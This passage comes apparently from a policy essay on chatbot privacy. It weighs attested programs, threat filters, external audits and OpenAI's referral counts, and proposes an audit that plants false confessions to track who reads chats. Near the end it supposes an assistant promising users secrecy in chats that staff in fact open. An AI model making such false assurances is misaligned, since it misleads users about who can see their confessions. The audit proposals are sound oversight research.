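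Attestation still makes a broken promise harder to hide. If a provider decided to log chats, or a court ordered it to, it would have to change the program, which would change h. Anyone watching the public list would see a new fingerprint and could ask what had changed. The reputation argument depends on the chance of detection, which this would raise.

A sealed program could also enforce a limited duty to report by running a filter for threats and releasing a chat to human reviewers only if the filter flagged it. Users would then know that no chat could get out any other way, which a written policy cannot prove. They might still not learn much about the threshold for flagging a chat, because modern filters are trained models whose outputs nobody can predict by reading the code, and a company that published its filter in full would help attackers evade it.

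*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that research on AI privacy favours private and decentralised computing, but that these techniques do little about uninformed consent or legal demands where companies collect data centrally. Most confessions still go to such companies, which is a reason not to expect too much from these techniques.

### Outside audits

Someone has to check what happens inside those companies, because people without access can only test what comes out. In May and June 2026, researchers tried to get harmful content from four chatbots for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*. About a third of the attempts succeeded, and Claude refused every version of one request that Gemini answered. These results are useful evidence about ability and integrity in the assistants' replies, but repeating the test would not show who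 reads the chats. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) comes closer by measuring how far chatbots expose the content of conversations and the identity of users.

An auditor with access could examine the list of employees who can open chats, the log of chats they opened and the reason recorded for each. If the auditor drew 3,000 entries at random from the log and found every reading justified, the share of unjustified readings would probably be below 0.1%, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 conversations. With a million readings a year, up to 1,000 could still be unjustified. The audit would also miss anyone who read a chat without leaving an entry in the log.

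An audit covers a past period and the systems the provider agreed to show. It does not bind the provider afterward, and a provider that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends laws requiring transparency so that independent bodies can oversee chatbots. A law could also specify what the auditor must see, which matters more for confessions than the audit's length.

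### What a count of referrals shows

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. If ChatGPT has 500 million users, which is a low estimate, the company reported about one user in 2.5 million that quarter. Users can't tell from the word "may" in its privacy policy how rare that is. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers also use "may" to describe training on users' chats, even though they train on them routinely.

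The figure of one in 2.5 million is an average over people who mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets. The chance is far higher for someone who writes that she has a gun and names a target. The nurse would want the rate for people who admit to stealing drugs, but the count covers only possible violence. Rijo points out that OpenAI also did not disclose how many chats its staff read, which agencies received the referrals or how many referrals led to charges.

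To support its claim that the referrals disrupt violent plans, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one of them about the Brazilian farmer. The authorities released him on 13 August after 54 days, so they must have detained him around 20 June, before the quarter began. His case is therefore not one of the 200 referrals, though it may be a good example of one.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 and every six months afterwards, but it will decide which findings are meaningful enough to publish. To help users judge the risk of confessing, the report would need to state how many chats humans read, how many users were reported for each kind of offence, including kinds with no reports, and how many of those reports proved mistaken. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company also plans to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and may pause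 accounts after several such chats. Counts of ended chats and paused accounts would show how often OpenAI found an alternative to calling the police.

A provider's own count of its referrals to police proves little if nobody can check it. Police forces could publish how many referrals they receive from each company, and an auditor could compare the two totals. A large gap would mean that one side was miscounting.

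### A test with planted confessions

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by typing false confessions and tracking them through a provider's systems. An independent auditor would need the provider's agreement in advance and access to its logs. The employees who review chats would know that such tests occur but not which chats were tests.

The researchers would create several thousand ordinary accounts. They would begin every chat by asking the assistant who could read the conversation and whether anyone would report them. In most chats they would then confess to something non-violent, such as taking sedatives from a hospital. In perhaps 100 they would make a threat, and the auditor would stop any report before it reached the police. The auditor would record who opened each chat, how long a decision took and what the provider would have released.

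For each chat, they could compare the assistant's answer with the published policy and the log. If staff opened none of 3,000 confessions about sedatives, the provider could truthfully state in its notice that the chance of staff opening one is below one in 1,000. If the assistant had promised secrecy in chats that staff opened, the provider would have to train it to stop promising secrecy and state the policy instead. If the log showed that the provider never volunteered evidence of theft, although its policy allowed this, the provider could give up that power and lose almost nothing. If it refused, users would have good reason to think it expected to use the power.
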